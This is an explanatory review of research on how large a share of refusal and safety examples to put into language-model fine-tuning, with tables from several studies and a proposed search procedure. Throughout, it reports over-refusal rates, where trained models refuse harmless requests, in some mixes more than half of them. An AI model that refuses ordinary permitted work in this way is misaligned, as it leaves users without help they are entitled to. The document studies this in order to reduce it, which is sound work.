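The idea that a small share of safety data is enough goes back to *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). The paper found that adding 3% safety examples, a few hundred in all, made a Llama model substantially safer with little effect on standard tests of ability. Too much safety training, however, made models refuse harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones.

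Refusals made up just under 5% of the mix that Lu and colleagues used. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters then resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, but one with 1.5 billion resisted only 75%.

A small share can also make a model less safe. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, such as maths, translation and coding, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. That came to between about 70 and 100 safety examples per run. They drew these either at random or with their own selection method, from two public safety datasets called BeaverTails and Aegis. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful prompts, averaged over the seven tasks, in per cent:

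| Model | Task data only | Random BeaverTails | Selected BeaverTails | Random Aegis | Selected Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2 | 59.2 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1 | 50.1 | 12.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8 | 88.3 | 62.4 | 37.8 | 30.0 |

At the same 1%, random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled harmful compliance in Llama, while random examples from Aegis cut it by almost two-thirds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noisy examples in BeaverTails caused the increase. Accuracy on the ordinary tasks generally changed by no more than about 2 points, so a developer who tested only those tasks would have missed the rise in harmful compliance.

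Their selection method, DataRx, is meant to pick examples that teach the model something new. It has the model respond to each harmful prompt, uses the model's internal activations to measure how much closer the dataset's response is to a refusal than the model's own, and adds the examples with the largest gaps to the mix. In a simpler test, the researchers split the Aegis prompts by whether the model already refused them and paired every prompt with the same refusal. In all three models, harmful compliance fell more after training on the prompts the model had not refused.

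DataRx also considers only examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal, which accounts for much of its advantage over random sampling. Another method applied the same restriction and then sampled evenly across types of harm. With BeaverTails, it reduced Llama's harmful compliance from 59.2% to 27.9%, while DataRx reduced it to 13.7%. With Aegis, the two methods were close, at 6.0% and 4.3% respectively.

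Zhang and colleagues varied the share of safety data when fine-tuning models on school maths. Adding more BeaverTails data made the models less safe. A little Aegis data made them much safer, but adding more sometimes raised harmful compliance again. Models that became safer generally also over-refused more.

The shop could do a version of this selection with little effort by running its current assistant on every candidate refusal and favouring the requests it gets wrong. This is the opposite of Kovalenko and Redchych's rule for near-misses, which kept only requests the untrained model had already declined.

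### The grid that settled on 1,200 and 1,200

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched for the best numbers of safety examples and over-refusal examples. Over-refusal examples pair harmless requests that sound dangerous with helpful answers. The researchers started with a Llama 3.1 model that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training.

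They first trained it on safety examples alone. Going from 600 to 1,000 examples cut the rate of unsafe responses on their validation set from 2.75% to 1.00%, and adding another 800 cut it only to 0.70%. They then tried 15 combinations of 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 safety examples with between 600 and 1,400 over-refusal examples, and chose 1,200 of each.

Because most of the combinations differ in total size, the grid mixes the effect of the ratio with the effect of having more data. Three of them total 2,400, which allows a fairer comparison:

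| Safety examples | Over-refusal examples | Unsafe responses | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.10% | 1.40% |
| 1,400 | 1,000 | 1.10% | 4.20% |

The validation sets had 2,000 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. The rise from 1.40% to 4.20%, from 7 wrong refusals to 21, is probably real, but the difference between 1.00% and 1.40% is only two prompts. The grid therefore supports a range of mixes with roughly equal numbers, not specifically 1,200 of each.

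The validation set also made over-refusal look much rarer than it was. Its harmless prompts came from the same generation process as the training examples. On five outside benchmarks, the model trained on the chosen mix refused an average of 28% of harmless requests, about 20 times the validation figure. Li and colleagues might have chosen a different ratio if they had validated on harder prompts.

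They did show that the model needed both kinds of example. They trained on 2,400 examples of each kind alone and compared the results with the mix, again averaging over the outside benchmarks:

| Training data | Unsafe responses | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 safety examples | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| 2,400 over-refusal examples | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| 1,200 of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

The same 2,400 mixed examples gave a different balance in Qwen3.5-9B, with 9.7% unsafe responses and 15.9% wrong refusals. To get the same level of safety from both models, a team would need a different mix for each.

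This training stage contained no general data. When Li and colleagues trained a finished instruction-following model on the mix, the model lost one to two points on general knowledge and school maths. The shop's mix would also need its general data, tool calls and logs.

### Why the best share differs

The best proportion of refusals depends on their kind, because each kind is easily confused with different requests. Requests that need a capability refusal resemble those that need a tool call, since both come with a tool list and often concern the same subject. *Hammer* reports the best overall score when about 10% of examples lacked the right tool, while When2Call's developers preferred one refusal or question for every two tool calls. For evidence refusals, the *Sufficient Context* experiments found that making 20% of the training answers "I don't know" did not restore abstention.

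Smaller models often need a larger share of safety data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter model to reach comparable safety. Meta also found it harder to balance safety against wrong refusals in smaller models.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, give a more recent comparison at a fixed ratio. They generated 64 responses to each of 5,000 disguised harmful prompts and kept the prompts that sometimes got a harmful response. They then trained on either the hardest half of these or a random half. In some runs they added one harmless prompt in the same disguise, such as a role-play, for every harmful one. The results are in per cent:

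| Model and harmful prompts | Harmful compliance, no harmless prompts | Harmful compliance, 1:1 | Over-refusal, no harmless prompts | Over-refusal, 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, hardest half | 2.1 | 5.1 | 83.8 | 49.0 |
| 8B, random half | 3.1 | 7.9 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| 3B, hardest half | 1.1 | 3.4 | 90.0 | 66.2 |
| 3B, random half | 0.9 | 6.8 | 91.4 | 52.4 |

With the 1:1 ratio, over-refusal ranged from 30% to 66%, depending on the model and the difficulty of the harmful prompts. Before training, the rates were 22% for the 8B model and 14% for the 3B model, so equal numbers did not prevent an increase in any of the four cases. The hardest prompts improved safety more but also caused more wrong refusals, so a developer who switches to harder prompts, as DataRx recommends, may also need more counterparts.

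The wording of the examples can matter as much as their number, as Kim and Kim found when they compared stock refusals with explanations.

The share of examples that express doubt can depend on what the model already knows rather than on the developer's choice. In R-Tuning and similar methods, these examples are the questions the model gets wrong, so a weak model receives a great many of them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a large loss of accuracy to training data dominated by "I don't know" and suggests limiting such responses to 20% or 30%. The safe way to apply a limit is to leave out some of the questions the model can't answer, because restoring their original answers would bring back the contradictory labels that spoiled the *Sufficient Context* mixes.

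General data has no universal best share either. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) varied the share of general data from 10% to 60% of the safety-training mix for a Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. Over-refusal did not fall steadily as the share rose, and the curve bent between 40% and 50%. Some of the unevenness may be due to chance, because the over-refusal test has only 184 prompts and a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points.

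The best proportion can also depend on what is measured. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) tested preference optimisation with general data making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the mix. More general data made models of every size easier to attack, and the paper recommends leaving it out. But the comparison measured only the attack success rate, not over-refusal.

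### Searching for the share

A search should change one proportion at a time. The shop could fix the total at 42,000 examples drawn, keep the general data, tool examples and harmless counterparts constant, and replace logged answers with capability refusals. If it added refusals without removing anything, it couldn't tell whether a change came from the proportion or from longer training.

The effect of the share of refusals in the mix depends on its odds, so the trial values should be closer together at the low end. Shares of 2%, 5%, 10%, 17% and 30% work well because each has roughly twice the odds of the one before. With only 602 distinct refusals, the 30% run would repeat each one about 21 times. Generating more refusals avoids this. If that isn't possible, an extra run with fewer distinct refusals at the same share would show how much repetition matters.

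OpenAI suggests training on the full dataset and on half of it to judge whether more examples would help. It expects each doubling to bring a similar improvement, so a gain of 2 points from half to full suggests that doubling the dataset again would add about 2 more. The half should keep the same proportions as the full dataset, because otherwise the change in proportions could also affect the result.

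Each share needs several runs with different random seeds. Over-refusal varied by as much as 6.5 points between repeated runs of López-Ávila and colleagues' recipes, more than many of the differences between neighbouring shares. Testing five shares with three seeds each takes 15 runs. If that is too many, the shop can run each share once and repeat only the best two or three. A smaller model is useful for finding mistakes in the data, but its best share may not suit the larger model.

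The developer can then plot refusal recall against over-refusal, with one point per run, and label each point with its tool-call accuracy. The developer can discard any share that another beats on all three measures. If a language model scores the responses, the plot should also show how many scores are missing. Menezes and colleagues found that their judge refused to score two of six safety questions whatever the response was, which had reduced the number of questions scored, unnoticed, in eight earlier reports.

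The costs of the two errors decide between the remaining shares. Suppose that 5% of requests call for a refusal and the search produces these invented results:

| Refusals in training | Refusal recall | Over-refusal | Tool-call accuracy | Penalty per 10,000 requests, if a wrong answer costs 4 | Penalty, if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 1% | 94% | 895 | 2,095 |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 93% | 590 | 1,190 |
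| 17% | 90% | 5% | 92% | 675 | 975 |
| 30% | 93% | 12% | 88% | 1,280 | 1,490 |

The best share is 5% if a wrong answer is 4 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and 17% if it is 10 times as bad. Going from 5% to 17% prevents 50 wrong answers but adds 285 wrong refusals per 10,000 requests, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than 5.7 times as bad. The earlier formula gave 17% even when a wrong answer was only 4 times as bad. In this example the measured results favour 5% in that case, and the shop should trust the measurements.

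The penalties don't cover tool calls with wrong arguments, so the shop could add a third penalty for them. That penalty should not cover every loss of tool-call accuracy, because refusing a request that needed a call already counts as a wrong refusal.

The best of 15 runs will look slightly better than it is, since some of its lead is luck. The shop should choose on one set of test items and confirm the choice on another, preferably one produced by a different process from the training data. It should also repeat the search for safety and evidence refusals, which occur at different rates in use and have different consequences.

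The result will go out of date, because the refusal rate in use changes with the product. If the shop adds a tool that edits addresses, the share of requests it has to refuse might fall from 5% to 2%. Keeping the training share at 5% would then inflate the odds of refusing by a factor of about 2.6, even if the shop had corrected every example about changing an address.
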